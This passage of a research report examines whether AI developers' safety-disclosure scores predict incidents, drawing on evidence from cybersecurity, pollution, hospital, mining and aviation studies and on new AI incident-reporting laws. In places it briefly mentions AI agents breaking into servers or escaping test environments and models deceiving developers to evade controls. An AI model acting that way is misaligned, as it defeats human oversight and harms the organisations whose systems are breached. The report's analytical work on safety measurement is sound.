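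The filings contain a general warning for nine incidents in ten but an admission for almost none, so thorough warnings do not seem to lead to frank reports, at least in securities filings. This does not settle whether the same is true of AI laboratories, which announce failures on their own websites. Anthropic, for example, published its three breaches in July 2026 before any outsider had, but it has no SEC filings in this sample. The UK reports look much the same as the American filings. Jaworski and Sutton's classifier labelled passages as past AI harm in seven of 9,821 reports, and when they read these by hand, only four described a real incident.

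*Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* (Jiang, Neyland and colleagues, 2026) found, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, that share prices react less to an incident when the company had disclosed its AI risks. Shareholders may have already allowed for the risk. Another possible explanation is that companies with long risk sections tend to be large, and one AI failure barely affects the value of a large company. Under either explanation, the result concerns shareholders' losses and has no bearing on how often incidents happen or how badly they hurt people.

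### A regression with text on both sides

One study does use the kind of model that a test of coverage scores calls for, with company effects, year effects and disclosure from earlier years. *When AI Disclosure Intensifies* (2026) follows 53 large American companies, mostly in technology, from 2020 to 2024. For each company and year it counts AI-related terms in the annual report, and it counts phrases that signal trouble with governance, such as material weaknesses in financial controls, restated accounts and investigations. The fitted relationship is

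ln(1 + trouble phrases) = 0.0148 × AI terms − 0.000060 × AI terms² + company and year effects.

The positive first term and negative second term make a curve that rises and then falls. It peaks at 0.0148 / (2 × 0.000060), or about 123 AI terms. At the peak, the quantity in the brackets is about 2.5 times what it would be with no AI terms, and by 234 terms, the most in any report, it has fallen back to about 1.2 times. In the paper's interpretation, companies that are new to AI outgrow their controls for a while, and companies further along have caught up.

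This would be an important finding if the study measured harm, since a straight-line correlation could miss such a pattern entirely. But the researcher measured trouble by counting phrases in the same annual report as the AI terms, and a longer report has more room for both. The researcher controlled for company size, profitability, debt and sales growth, but not for report length. The troubles also don't have to involve AI, so a company that restates its revenue scores the same as one under investigation over an algorithm. If a chatbot harmed a user and no regulator or accountant took an interest, the measure would miss it.

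The explanatory variable, a count of terms in company reports, is also loosely defined. Explicit AI terms alone appeared 0 to 33 times per report in 2024, with an average of about 8. The main count reaches 234 because it includes broader terms for automated and data-driven systems, and the curve peaks at 123, far above the 2024 maximum for explicit AI terms. The falling part of the curve rests on 7.5 percent of the observations, or about 20 reports. The paper notes this limitation and describes the decline as consistent with better governance but not proof of it.

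The study's timing checks are better than those in most work on the subject. AI terms from earlier years still predicted trouble phrases, while current AI terms predicted the previous year's trouble only weakly and inconsistently. That makes it less likely that companies write about AI because they are in trouble. But the outcome measure is still trouble phrases rather than recorded incidents. A comparable study of AI safety would keep the company and year effects, replace the word count with a coverage score, and measure recorded AI incidents per unit of use instead of trouble phrases. The nearest precedents come from cybersecurity, where researchers have compared companies' risk warnings with the breaches that followed.

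## What tests of disclosures and ratings found in other industries

By the late 1990s, listed American companies were describing the risk of hacking in their annual reports, and newspapers were covering break-ins. Researchers could therefore compare what a company wrote with what later happened to it.

### The wording of a security warning

Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009), in *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk*, searched four national newspapers and two technology news sites for breaches at listed companies between 1997 and 2008. They found 62 companies with usable cases and collected the security warnings in the last annual report before each breach. For comparison, they took one annual report, from a random year, for each of 62 listed companies with no reported breach. Many companies had written nothing about security, so the 124 companies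 had only 77 warnings in total, 43 of them in reports that preceded a breach.

Software sorted the warnings into four clusters by vocabulary, and a second program used the clusters to predict which companies would have a breach, dividing the warnings into two groups. In one group, about 75 percent of the warnings came from companies without a breach, and the wording included verbs such as "implement" and "prevent". In the other, about 80 percent came from companies that later had a breach, and the typical words were nouns such as "disaster", "interruption" and "loss". Companies that described acting on the risk had fewer reported breaches than companies that only named it. Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013) published a later version under the same title, which describes the safer group's wording as "risk-mitigation themes".

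Both versions give the program's accuracy as about 77 percent, but guessing "breach" every time would have been right for 56 percent of the warnings. The table behind the 77 percent covers 62 warnings, the number used to train the program, and its counts match the training results. The program did no worse on the 15 warnings held back in each trial, but the clusters came from all 77 warnings, including those 15, and the researchers chose the number of clusters that gave the fewest errors. A fair test would use companies not used in any of these steps.

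Half the companies in the sample had a breach, far more than in real life. Suppose 2 percent of all disclosing companies have a newsworthy breach in a year, and the program puts 80 percent of them and 26 percent of the others in the riskier group, as it did in the study. A company in the riskier group would then have about a 6 percent chance of a breach, compared with about 0.6 percent in the safer group. That tenfold difference could matter to an insurer, but about 94 of every 100 companies in the riskier group would have no reported breach that year.

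The program's accuracy also rose from 75 to 79 percent on larger samples with more unbreached companies, but this is weak support. If the added companies wrote warnings as often as the original ones, about three quarters of the warnings in the largest sample came from unbreached companies, and guessing "no breach" every time would have been nearly as accurate as the program.

Confounds are a bigger worry. A breach entered the data only if a national newspaper or a large technology site covered it, so the breached companies were probably better known than the randomly chosen ones. About 41 percent of the breached companies were in one industry category, which includes software and computer services. The classification held up when the researchers controlled for industry, type of breach and earlier disclosures, but they list no control for size. The breached companies' reports also date from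 just before their breaches, while the other companies' reports come from any year in the period, and the way companies write about hackers changed a good deal between 1997 and 2008.

The main analysis left out companies that wrote nothing about security. When the researchers added these companies as a fifth cluster, the program put them in the safer group, and about 85 percent of that group had no breach. A likely reason is that silent companies were less exposed, since a company with no website and no customer database has little to write about and little to steal. A coverage score gives silent companies zero, so in this sample a score based only on whether a company mentioned hacking might well have risen with the number of breaches.

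Text like Amazon's report for 2000, which the researchers reprint as an example, is hard to score. Amazon wrote that it continually needed to add software and upgrade its systems to prevent interruptions, then admitted, "We do not have backup systems or a formal disaster recovery plan". A checklist would record a missing safeguard and a search for action verbs would find "prevent", but a reader would learn more from the admission itself than from either result.

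The result suggests one useful rule for scoring AI disclosures, which is to give credit for describing an action but not for naming a risk, much as Jaworski and Sutton did with UK annual reports. The researchers caution that some companies may disclose a lot but invest little, and that others may invest heavily but refuse to say so. They also doubt that managers would reword their warnings to look safer, because companies issue warnings that only name a risk mainly to avoid lawsuits. An AI developer has a much stronger reason to reword its disclosures if its public score depends on the wording.

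### When everyone starts to disclose

In 2011 the SEC published guidance on how companies should report cybersecurity risks. *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors* (Li, No and Wang, 2018) compared companies' annual reports with the incidents they later reported, both before and after the guidance. Before it, companies that included a cybersecurity warning differed from those that did not in how often they later reported incidents. Afterwards the link was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the guidance may have led companies to disclose the risk regardless of how much risk they faced.

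Warnings can stop predicting incidents even if no company's risk changes. Suppose 20 of 100 companies are attractive targets with a 20 percent chance of an incident each year, and the other 80 have a 5 percent chance. Before the guidance, 12 of the targets and 16 of the others include a warning. The average chance of an incident is 11.4 percent for companies with a warning and 6.7 percent for those without. After the guidance, 90 percent of both kinds include a warning, and the average is 8 percent whether or not a company includes one.

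The warnings had predicted incidents because companies that knew they were at risk were more likely to write them. They indicated exposure, so a buyer who took them as a sign of care would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The length of the warnings was also related to later incidents, and the paper doesn't report that this link disappeared. It is plausible that the link lasted, since any company can easily copy a standard paragraph, but one with little to say has no reason to write three pages.

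AI disclosure has already changed in a similar way without any AI-specific rule from the SEC. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. A yes-or-no measure of whether a company mentions AI risk was therefore probably informative in 2023 and is much less so now. The same could happen to safety frameworks, because a law that requires every large developer to publish one makes having one uninformative. The content of the frameworks could still differ between companies.

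The timing of a study matters for the same reason. If researchers pool years from before and after a disclosure rule, they will average a period when disclosures were linked to outcomes with one when they weren't, and the result will describe neither. They should estimate the two periods separately, though with a dozen AI developers they would have very few observations for each.

### Ratings made from outside

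An outsider can also rate a company's security without reading its documents. BitSight, a commercial rating firm, scans the internet for signs of trouble, such as infected computers sending spam from a company's network. *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) tested whether BitSight's ratings of American hospitals from 2014 to 2019 were related to data breaches. It used a logistic regression, which models the odds of a yes-or-no event, on 3,528 observations, each covering one hospital in one year.

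Hospitals with low cybersecurity ratings were more likely to have a breach, with a 14 to 33 percent chance in a given year. As a group, hospitals also had lower ratings than the thousand largest American companies. Jercich reports in *Hospitals lag other companies in cybersecurity risk ratings* that they remained more vulnerable to malware, spam and botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

The breach records are much better than anything available for AI. Hospitals must report breaches that affect 500 or more people to the US Department of Health and Human Services, which publishes them. A hospital can still miss a breach or report it late, but the duty is the same regardless of a hospital's size or fame. The threshold does favour small hospitals, since one that treats 400 people a year will rarely have a breach that affects 500.

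BitSight's ratings also take publicly known breaches into account, so a breach can lower a hospital's rating. The rating then partly reflects the outcome it is supposed to predict, as the Future of Life Institute's index does. A study should therefore use only ratings from before the breach and include past breaches as a separate variable.

For AI, the closest counterpart to a BitSight rating is a test that outsiders run on a live product, for example by sending a chatbot thousands of messages from simulated users in distress. Such a test would detect a missing safeguard even if the company's policy described it well, but it wouldn't show how the company handles complaints or who can stop a release. A network scan also examines the same machines that attackers target, whereas simulated users may not behave like real ones. The hospital result supports rating AI companies on observed behaviour,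 but it doesn't support coverage scores, because the hospitals' ratings didn't depend on how they described their security.

### Ratings of polluters

Environmental researchers have an outcome measure that AI researchers lack. Since the late 1980s, American plants above a certain size have had to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The plants estimate the figures themselves, so the data contain errors, but a plant must file whether or not its owner publishes a sustainability report.

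*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, working paper 2007, journal version 2009) tested the environmental ratings of KLD Research & Analytics, which sold ratings of large companies to investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. KLD listed each company's "strengths", such as programmes to prevent pollution, and its "concerns", such as heavy fines or emissions.

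KLD's environmental concerns summarised past performance fairly well. Companies with more concerns had more pollution and more regulatory violations in later years, and the link was slight but statistically significant. KLD's environmental strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations. KLD also made poor use of public data, which suggests that someone with the same information could have forecast pollution better.

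Like KLD's strengths, coverage scores give credit for programmes and good intentions and subtract nothing for harm. If the pattern holds for AI, a company's past incidents will predict its future ones better than its documents will, so a study of coverage scores should test whether they improve predictions after controlling for last year's incident rate. The slight effect of KLD's concerns is also discouraging, because KLD was rating outcomes that regulators already measured.

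Ratings can also change the companies they describe. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) summarises a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s. The researchers expected the ratings to push laggards to improve, but found that companies with favourable ratings later reduced their ESG performance. If AI companies react the same way, a high score could be followed by more incidents even if it was accurate when published. Part of such a fall may be regression to the mean, since companies that do unusually well one year tend to be closer to average later.

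A rater's methods also affect the result. *Measuring Corporate Environmental Performance* (Delmas and Blass, 2010) notes that rating organisations had no standard method and often kept theirs confidential, so their results differed widely. It compares 15 chemical companies and finds that those with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to release more toxic chemicals and comply less well with regulations. With 15 companies, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant, so this finding is more an illustration than an estimate. But because all the companies are in one industry and handle dangerous substances, differences in their products explain less of the result than they would in a sample that also included banks.

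### Why two pollution studies disagree

The best-known disagreement in this literature is between Patten's *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (2002) and *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (2008) by Clarkson, Li and colleagues. Both compared companies' environmental disclosures with their toxic releases, but they reached opposite results.

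| | Patten | Clarkson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 131 American companies from a range of industries | 191 American companies from the five most polluting industries |
| Text | Annual reports | Voluntary environmental and social responsibility reports |
| Pollution measure | Toxic releases, adjusted for company size | Toxic releases, adjusted for company size |
| Result | Heavier polluters disclosed more | Cleaner companies disclosed more |

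Patten controlled for company size and for whether the industry was environmentally sensitive, so his result isn't just due to oil companies writing more than software companies. The difference between the documents the two studies examined probably matters more. A company with contaminated land has to tell its shareholders about clean-up costs, lawsuits and new regulations, while a clean company has none of these to report. Clarkson and colleagues looked only at voluntary disclosures.

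Two studies of disclosure and pollution can reach opposite findings and both be right if they count different kinds of pages. In an invented example, a heavy polluter writes six pages that the law requires and one voluntary page, while a cleaner rival writes one required page and four voluntary ones. The polluter writes more in total, seven pages against five, but the rival writes four times as much voluntary text. A researcher who counts every page will find that the company that discloses more pollutes more, and one who counts only the voluntary pages will find the reverse.

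Clarkson and colleagues also scored disclosures differently, using an index based on the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative, an organisation that sets standards for sustainability reports. The index gives most weight to items that are hard to fake, such as emissions figures, and little to general statements of commitment, which a heavy polluter can make with far less risk to itself than publishing its emissions. Even in this study, companies whose public standing was under threat tended to make more unverifiable claims, so the motive suggested by Patten's result was still present.

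AI indexes mix checkable facts, such as test results and named outside auditors, with statements of principle. A researcher could split any existing index into these two parts and correlate each with incidents. If Clarkson and colleagues' result carries over, higher scores on checkable facts should go with fewer incidents, while higher scores on statements of principle should go with more incidents or show no relationship. The split would only require relabelling the items, because the item-level scores for SaferAI's ratings and the transparency index are already public.

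Both pollution studies test whether a company's pollution explains how much it discloses, but a buyer of AI systems needs to know whether disclosure in one year predicts harm in the next. Differences in product mix would also distort a comparison of AI developers more than they distorted the later study, which covered five industries that all burn, refine, mine or mix materials.

### Processes and deaths in hospitals

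Health care data can test whether following good practices predicts less harm, without the doubt about whether a documented practice is actually followed. *Relationship Between Medicare's Hospital Compare Performance Measures and Mortality Rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) compared ten measures of care at 3,657 American hospitals with death rates among patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. The measures came from a government website and show how often each hospital follows recommended steps for treating heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, such as giving aspirin to a patient who arrives with a heart attack. The study adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were.

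Hospitals that followed the measured care steps more often had only slightly lower mortality. For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile of the measures had 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients during the stay than hospitals at the 25th, 6 fewer within 30 days and 12 fewer within a year. The differences were 1 to 2 deaths per 1,000 for heart failure and 1 to 5 for pneumonia. Even hospitals in the top quarter on every measure for a condition had only 8 to 18 fewer deaths per 1,000 than hospitals in the bottom quarter on every measure.

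Clinical trials gave good evidence for the treatment steps that Medicare's website tracked. But those steps are a small part of what keeps a patient alive, and many hospitals already followed them most of the time, so hospitals differed little. Both problems apply to AI checklists, which have two more. Most of the safety measures they list have not been tested in trials, and they score companies' descriptions of their practices, whereas Medicare's website recorded what staff did to patients. Across thousands of hospitals, practices supported by trials separated good hospitals from average ones by half a percentage point in death rates. It would be surprising if descriptions of less-tested practices separated AI companies by much more.

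The study could detect such small differences only because it was so large. Suppose 16 percent of heart attack patients die within 30 days at one group of hospitals and 15.4 percent at another. A researcher would need about 58,000 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if the hospitals also differed in other ways. Medicare has that many patients, but no AI incident database has nearly that many cases.

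Mortality is also hard to misreport, which makes it useful for checking measures that are easier to misreport. Howell, Burns and colleagues did this in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015). Staff in English hospitals report anything that went wrong, or nearly did, to a national system. The researchers analysed almost 5.9 million reports from acute hospitals. About 70 percent described events that did no harm, and 0.9 percent described severe harm or death.

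The number of incident reports per hospital had no significant relationship with mortality or patient satisfaction. Hospitals with more reports had fewer legal claims per bed. Reporting was higher where staff said that reports were confidential and that managers told them what had happened as a result of reports. The researchers concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is, because a high rate may reflect a healthy willingness to report incidents.

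English hospitals share one reporting system, one set of definitions and one employer, the National Health Service, and their report counts still couldn't be used to rank them. AI developers share none of these, so this finding is the strongest warning for anyone who plans to count the incidents that AI companies disclose about themselves. The fall in legal claims is harder to interpret. Open hospitals may be more honest with injured patients, and patients who get an explanation may be less likely to sue, even if the number of injuries is the same. If the same is true of AI companies, lawsuits would also be a biased outcome, in favour of open companies.

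### Certified safety systems and injuries

A certificate falls between a company's own description and a measured result, because an outside auditor has visited and checked that a system exists. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel tested one in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* The standard, OHSAS 18001, set out how an organisation should find hazards, train staff, investigate accidents and review its own performance, but it didn't require a low injury rate. They matched lists of certified workplaces from several large certification companies to injury records that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from employers.

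Workplaces that went on to get a safety certificate already had fewer injuries than others. Certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about another 20 percent compared with similar uncertified workplaces. A customer can use the certificate to choose a safer supplier whether or not certification caused the difference. A government considering making the standard compulsory should count only the 20 percent reduction, and should expect a smaller one from firms that didn't volunteer.

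Most people who look up an AI company's coverage score are in the customer's position. It doesn't matter to them whether disclosure makes a company safer, as long as careful companies disclose more. The workplace study is the best evidence from the industries covered here that a score for having a management system, rather than for good results, can help identify careful companies.

AI has a standard of the same family, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. The injury study had three advantages that would be difficult to reproduce in a study of this standard. Certified workplaces numbered in the thousands, whereas there are only a few dozen significant AI developers. Injuries are common, so a workplace of 500 people with 3 injuries per 100 workers a year has 15 a year. Employers must also log injuries in a set format. They may leave some out, which would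 make certified workplaces look safer than they are if certification made managers more anxious about their numbers, but certified and uncertified workplaces must both keep a log.

Unlike SaferAI and the transparency index, certification also involves visits by auditors. A company must show that its staff use the system, so one that only writes a good document should fail the audit. But the company pays the auditor, so some auditors are surely too lenient. The embedded outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could provide a similar check, though they would cover the developers that least need persuading.

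### Minor events and passenger deaths

Because catastrophes are rare, researchers may want to use frequent small failures as a proxy. Aviation has the best records for testing this idea. Barnett and Wang tested it in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), which includes a comparison of large American jet airlines during the 1990s.

Their measure of severe harm is the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will be killed. For each crash they take the share of the passengers who died, add up these shares, and divide by the number of flights:

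mortality risk = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) / N,

where xᵢ is the share killed in crash i and N is the number of flights. If an airline flies 2 million flights, loses everyone on one and a fifth of the passengers on another, its risk is 1.2 in 2 million, or about 1 in 1.7 million. The measure ignores how full the aircraft was, which is a matter of luck, and treats a crash that most people survive as less serious than one that nobody does.

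Barnett and Wang found that airlines with more non-fatal accidents and incidents per flight had, if anything, a somewhat lower mortality risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect if minor events forecast disasters.

The result gives no support for ranking airlines by their minor events, but it doesn't show that minor events protect passengers. There were few large airlines, and fatal crashes were so rare that a single one could move an airline from the best rank to the worst, so a weak positive link between minor events and fatal crashes could easily have gone unseen. Some airlines may have reported small problems more conscientiously. Minor and fatal events may also have different causes. For example, a flight attendant breaking an ankle in turbulence has little in common with an aircraft flying into a mountain.

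This weakness is more severe in AI incident counts. A lawyer's invented citations, a rude chatbot and an agent that breaks into another company's servers all count as incidents, but nothing suggests that the first two predict the third. Airline events at least come from one activity, involve similar aircraft and must be reported to a regulator. A better proxy for a disaster would be an incident with the same mechanism, such as a contained escape from a test environment as a proxy for an uncontained escape.

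### What was rated, and who recorded the harm

The studies disagree less when one groups them by what the rater looked at.

| What researchers rated | Who recorded the harm | Link with harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | | |
| Security warnings (Wang, Rees and Kannan) | Newspapers and technology sites | Fewer breaches with action words |
| Presence of a cybersecurity warning (Li, No and Wang) | Reported incidents | Present before the guidance, not significant after it |
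| Annual reports (Patten) | Plants, under a legal duty | More disclosure with more pollution |
| Voluntary reports (Clarkson and colleagues) | Plants, under a legal duty | More disclosure with less pollution |
| **Processes and programmes** | | |
| KLD strengths (Chatterji and colleagues) | Plants and regulators | No accurate prediction |
| Reporting and management quality (Delmas and Blass) | Plants and regulators | Better quality with more releases |
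| Recommended care (Werner and Bradlow) | Medicare | Slightly fewer deaths |
| **Certified systems** | | |
| OHSAS 18001 (Viswanathan and colleagues) | Employers, in a set format | About 20 percent fewer injuries |
| **Observed performance** | | |
| KLD concerns (Chatterji and colleagues) | Plants and regulators | Slightly more pollution and violations |
| Security ratings (Choi and Johnson) | Hospitals, under a legal duty | More breaches with low ratings |
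| Staff incident reports (Howell and colleagues) | Hospital mortality data | None |
| Minor aviation events (Barnett and Wang) | Records of fatal crashes | Weakly negative |

Measures based on text gave the least stable results. Their link with harm changed direction depending on the kind of document, and one regulator's guidance removed it. The certified system did better, as did the two ratings in which outsiders judged performance. The two measures of observed performance that failed both used events that the organisations helped report, and in both cases more reports may have reflected greater openness. Observing performance therefore helps only if the organisation being rated doesn't control how much of it becomes visible.

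Outcome records matter as much. Where the law required every organisation to report, researchers could detect effects as small as half a percentage point or study thousands of workplaces. Where outcomes came from newspapers, as in the first cybersecurity study, an organisation's fame could have accounted for an unknown part of the result. Most AI studies would combine the weakest kind of disclosure measure with the weakest kind of outcome record, since coverage scores are ratings of text and the incident databases rely mainly on the press.

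A researcher can improve the disclosure score or the measure of harm separately. Replacing the score with an audit or an outside test would remove the effect of good writing, but newspapers would still decide which harms count. Keeping the score and counting only harms that companies must report by law, such as crashes of self-driving cars, would give coverage scores the fairest test now possible. However, that test would cover only a handful of companies, and the safety indexes have mostly not scored their documents.

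## Study designs that could separate cause from correlation

Even with perfect records, developers with high coverage scores would differ from others in size, products and openness. Researchers can account for some of these differences by comparing a company with itself, or by using dates and records that no company controls.

### Comparing kinds of harm within one company

Companies rarely document every kind of safety measure equally well. One developer may describe its privacy measures in detail and write almost nothing about fraud, while another does the opposite. If more detailed documentation accompanies better protection, the first developer should have few privacy incidents relative to its fraud incidents.

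To test this, a researcher assigns each item on a checklist to the risk types it ought to prevent, so that every company gets a separate coverage score for each type. The researcher then sorts the incidents into the same types, as Allmendinger and colleagues did for the securities-filing study. A suitable regression is

log(expected incidentsᵢᵣₜ) = β × scoreᵢ,ᵣ,ₜ₋₁ + aᵢₜ + gᵣₜ

where i is the company, r the risk type and t the year. The company-by-year effect aᵢₜ absorbs anything that raises all of a company's counts in one year by the same proportion. Total use does this, and so do fame and a company-wide habit of admitting failures, so the researcher needs no figures on users. The effect gᵣₜ absorbs whatever makes one kind of harm more common or more newsworthy at every company.

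An invented example with two companies and one year shows the comparison.

| | Company G | Company H |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy measures documented | 80% | 30% |
| Fraud measures documented | 20% | 60% |
| Privacy incidents | 12 | 5 |
| Fraud incidents | 30 | 5 |
| Privacy incidents per fraud incident | 0.4 | 1.0 |

G has about four times as many incidents as H, but that may only be because it has more users. G's ratio of privacy incidents to fraud incidents is 60 percent lower than H's. G's coverage score is 60 points higher for privacy than for fraud, while H's is 30 points lower, a difference of 90 points. Compounded over those 90 points, the 60 percent gap is equivalent to about 10 percent fewer incidents for each 10 points of coverage.

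Differences that affect only one kind of harm don't cancel out. If G runs a marketplace where strangers contact each other, its users may meet twice as many scammers, relative to privacy risks, as H's users do. That alone would halve G's ratio, leaving the documents to account for only about 2 percent fewer incidents per 10 points. A company can also be more open about one kind of harm than another. If its security team publishes reports on the scammers it catches, those reports add to both its fraud record and its fraud score. Companies also tend to write most about the risks they face most, as Tesla does about crashes, which makes good coverage of a risk look as if it causes incidents.

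Adding a separate effect for each company and risk type would remove any of these differences that stay constant over time. Like the company effects in the basic regression, though, this works only if scores change.

The design also can't test measures that protect against every type of risk, such as a whistleblower channel or an executive in charge of risk. These measures raise a company's score equally for every type, so the company-by-year effect absorbs them. The regression therefore tests safeguards against specific risks, not the coverage score as a whole. Eight companies and six risk types give 48 observations a year instead of eight, but many would be zeros.

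### Harms that the measures should not affect

A placebo outcome is a problem that the scored measures can't plausibly affect but that victims and reporters would record in much the same way as the incidents being studied. For safeguards against self-harm, it could be the number of court filings with invented citations. For a whole coverage score, it could be the number of service outages or billing disputes.

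The researcher runs the same regression on a placebo outcome, such as outages, that safety disclosures should not affect. If companies with higher disclosure scores also have fewer outages, some other difference between the companies is probably reducing them. Suppose a 20-point higher score goes with 30 percent fewer privacy incidents and 20 percent fewer outages. If that other difference affects both equally, disclosures could explain a 12.5 percent reduction in privacy incidents (1 − 0.7/0.8).

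A suitable placebo outcome is hard to choose. If outages are the placebo for privacy leaks, careful managers may prevent both, and subtracting the placebo estimate would then remove part of a real effect. A placebo with only five events a year is also useless, because it would show no clear link even if a strong confound were present.

### A disclosure law for mines

Most confounds arise because companies choose what to disclose. A law that requires disclosure from some companies but not from similar ones removes that choice. Congress created such a requirement for American mining in the Dodd-Frank Act, after a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Companies registered with the SEC had to list their mines' safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports, and to announce any order warning of imminent danger within four business days.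 Mines with other owners had no such duty. The safety regulator had published the same records on its website since 2000, so the law changed only how widely the records circulated.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, used this law for a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change at the mines the law covered with the change at other mines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serious injuries per 100 full-time workers a year fell from 1.60 to 1.18 at covered mines and from 1.40 to 1.19 at the others. The other mines improved by 15 percent, so the covered mines would have been expected to reach 1.36 without the law. Their rate of 1.18 is 13 percent below that.

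The working paper *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016) also estimated a 13 percent fall in injuries, along with an 11 percent fall in safety citations per hour of inspection. The data ran from 2002 to 2013, and the injury analysis covered 2,168 disclosing mines and 8,321 others. The analysis included an effect for each mine to account for lasting differences such as the type of rock. But coal mines under the law produced 7.1 percent less coal per hour worked, a loss the researchers estimated at about 0.9 percent of revenue.

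A difference-in-differences study assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the law. Nobody can observe that, but Christensen and colleagues checked it in several ways. The two groups showed no significant difference in trend before 2010. They also responded alike to an earlier safety law, the MINER Act of 2006, which applied to every mine. That law also followed a disaster, so public anger probably doesn't explain the result. Matching mines on size and type changed the result little.

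The researchers also checked whether inspectors had been more lenient with companies that now had to publish their citations. Minor citations fell, but they should have risen if inspectors had relabelled serious violations as minor ones, which companies didn't have to list. For injuries, the researchers counted only those that led to a week's absence, permanent disability or death, because a mine can hardly hide these.

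The result is good evidence that disclosure can cause safer behaviour, but two things limit what it implies for AI. First, the mines published their violations, whereas a coverage score counts descriptions of safeguards. The closest AI equivalent would be a compulsory list of incidents in each company's annual report. Second, the pressure on the mines seems to have come from investors, and a developer without public shareholders would feel less of it. Share prices fell by 0.41 percent on average in the two days after a danger announcement. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after these announcements as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. *Identification and generalizability in accounting research* (Glaeser and Guay, 2017) discusses how far the mine result extends to other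 compulsory disclosures.

The mining law started on one date. When laws start on different dates, companies covered later can serve as the comparison group until their own law begins. A careless analysis will also use companies that are already covered, which can bias the result if a law's effect grows over time. Suppose two groups each have 100 incidents a year, and a law cuts that to 90 in its first year and 80 in its second. If group 2 comes under the law a year after group 1, then in group 2's first year its incidents fall from 100 to 90 while group 1's fall from 90 to 80. Group 1's drop is proportionally larger, so the law appears to have raised group 2's incidents by about 1 percent. Researchers should therefore compare newly covered companies only with companies that no law covers yet.

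### Whether the AI laws can play the same part

Several new laws require AI developers to publish safety documents and report incidents. The table gives their state in November 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Are the incident reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | No, but the state will publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
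| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | The law doesn't require it |
| The EU's AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | The law doesn't require it |

California's law shortens the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The source for New York's deadline is the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

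Illinois enacted a fourth law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes it as the third part of a coordinated set and the only American law that requires AI laboratories to have an independent third party audit their safety practices.

Few incidents would meet the Californian definition. According to Counsel Stack, the statute's list includes unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model to get round its developer's controls outside a test. A catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion of theft or damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Most of the summer's break-ins would probably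 not have counted, because they happened during tests and injured nobody.

The European duty may miss such cases too. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty depends on how regulators read one definition. OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems intrusion, and it hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

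The effects of these laws are harder to isolate than those of the mining law, because there is no good comparison group. Almost every leading developer has customers in California, and Dunne expects many to follow the strictest common standard everywhere instead of running separate systems. New York's later start doesn't help much. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the state's requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, so a developer that complied in 2026 will have nothing new to publish in 2027. The small developers that the laws exempt are a poor comparison because they have far fewer users and weaker models.

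A law that starts disclosure and incident reporting on the same day changes both what companies disclose and how likely incidents are to be recorded, so a regression would find only the combined effect. Developers also still decide which events to report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine industries and found few reporting systems that aim both to learn from incidents and to punish companies, partly because the threat of fines deters people from reporting. Penalties reach $1 million per violation under California's SB 53 and $3 million for repeat violations under New York's law.

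The most promising design compares kinds of harm at the same companies. SB 53's frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so privacy leaks and discrimination could serve as the comparison group. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so a researcher would have to count smaller events with the same mechanism, such as agents escaping from a test environment. This design controls for changes in use and fame that affect the whole company. But escapes clearly became more newsworthy than privacy leaks in 2026, so the comparison fails.

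California could help by publishing separate totals of incident reports for the developers with the highest coverage scores and those with the lowest. SB 53 exempts the reports themselves from the state's public records law, and CalMatters (2025) points out that the anonymised summary won't identify the models involved. But the state knows which company sent each report, and the totals would reveal little about any single company if each group were large enough. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California still has to decide how to sort incident information.

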